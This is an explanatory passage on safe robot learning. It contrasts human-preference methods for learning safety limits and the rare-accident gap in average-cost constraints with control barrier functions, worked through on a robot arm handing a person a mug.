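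Choosing clips for their novelty, as Chirra and colleagues do, helps only after the robot has reached the dangerous state, which is acceptable in simulation but may be too late on a physical robot. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest marking the approach to a catastrophe as unsafe. A car near a cliff would then count as a failure, and people can observe that situation under controlled conditions. This method works only if people can recognize the danger before the catastrophe happens.

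A limit on average cost can allow a rare accident even if the cost function is perfect. An accident with a cost of 1,000 that happens once in 10,000 attempts adds only 0.1 to the average. Under a limit of 4, the robot could accept that risk to save a little time. A limit of zero would forbid the risk, but a program that estimates the average from a few thousand attempts may never record the accident.

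### Enforcing a limit in the controller

An engineer who can name and measure a hazard can enforce the safety limit with a *control barrier function* instead of learning it from people. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2022), Cosner, Tucker and colleagues combined such a function with feedback from people, who compared behaviours and judged whether they were safe. They used this feedback to tune the controller's parameters, which set the trade-off between robust safety and performance.

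A control barrier function *h* gives each state a number that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For the mug arm, *h* could be the distance to the person minus 0.3 metres. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach the person at up to 1 metre per second from 80 cm away, at up to 0.2 metres per second from 40 cm away, and not at all at 30 cm. The permitted speed shrinks to zero at the boundary, so an arm that starts outside it never crosses it.

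People's preferences can still shape how the arm moves. With a higher α, the arm keeps its speed and brakes late, while with a lower α it slows down early. Someone could compare clips of both and choose whichever feels more comfortable. If the controller's equations and measurements are accurate, a mistaken answer might make the arm unpleasant to sit beside, but it would not bring the arm closer than 30 cm. In the methods that learn the cost from people, a mistaken answer can change the safety limit.

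The rule also applies in states that nobody has judged, which no set of comparisons can ensure. But the engineer needs accurate equations for the arm's movement, reliable measurements of the distance, and motors that can carry out the permitted commands. Even then, the arm cannot keep its distance if the person leans in faster than it can back away. A larger margin allows for some error but makes the robot move more cautiously. Cosner and colleagues used people's feedback to tune this trade-off, so mistaken answers could make their robot less safe. The barrier also covers only the hazard it describes, so an arm that stays 31 cm away can still spill hot coffee. Researchers have also learned barrier functions from expert demonstrations, as Li and colleagues note, but the boundary then depends again on what the data show.
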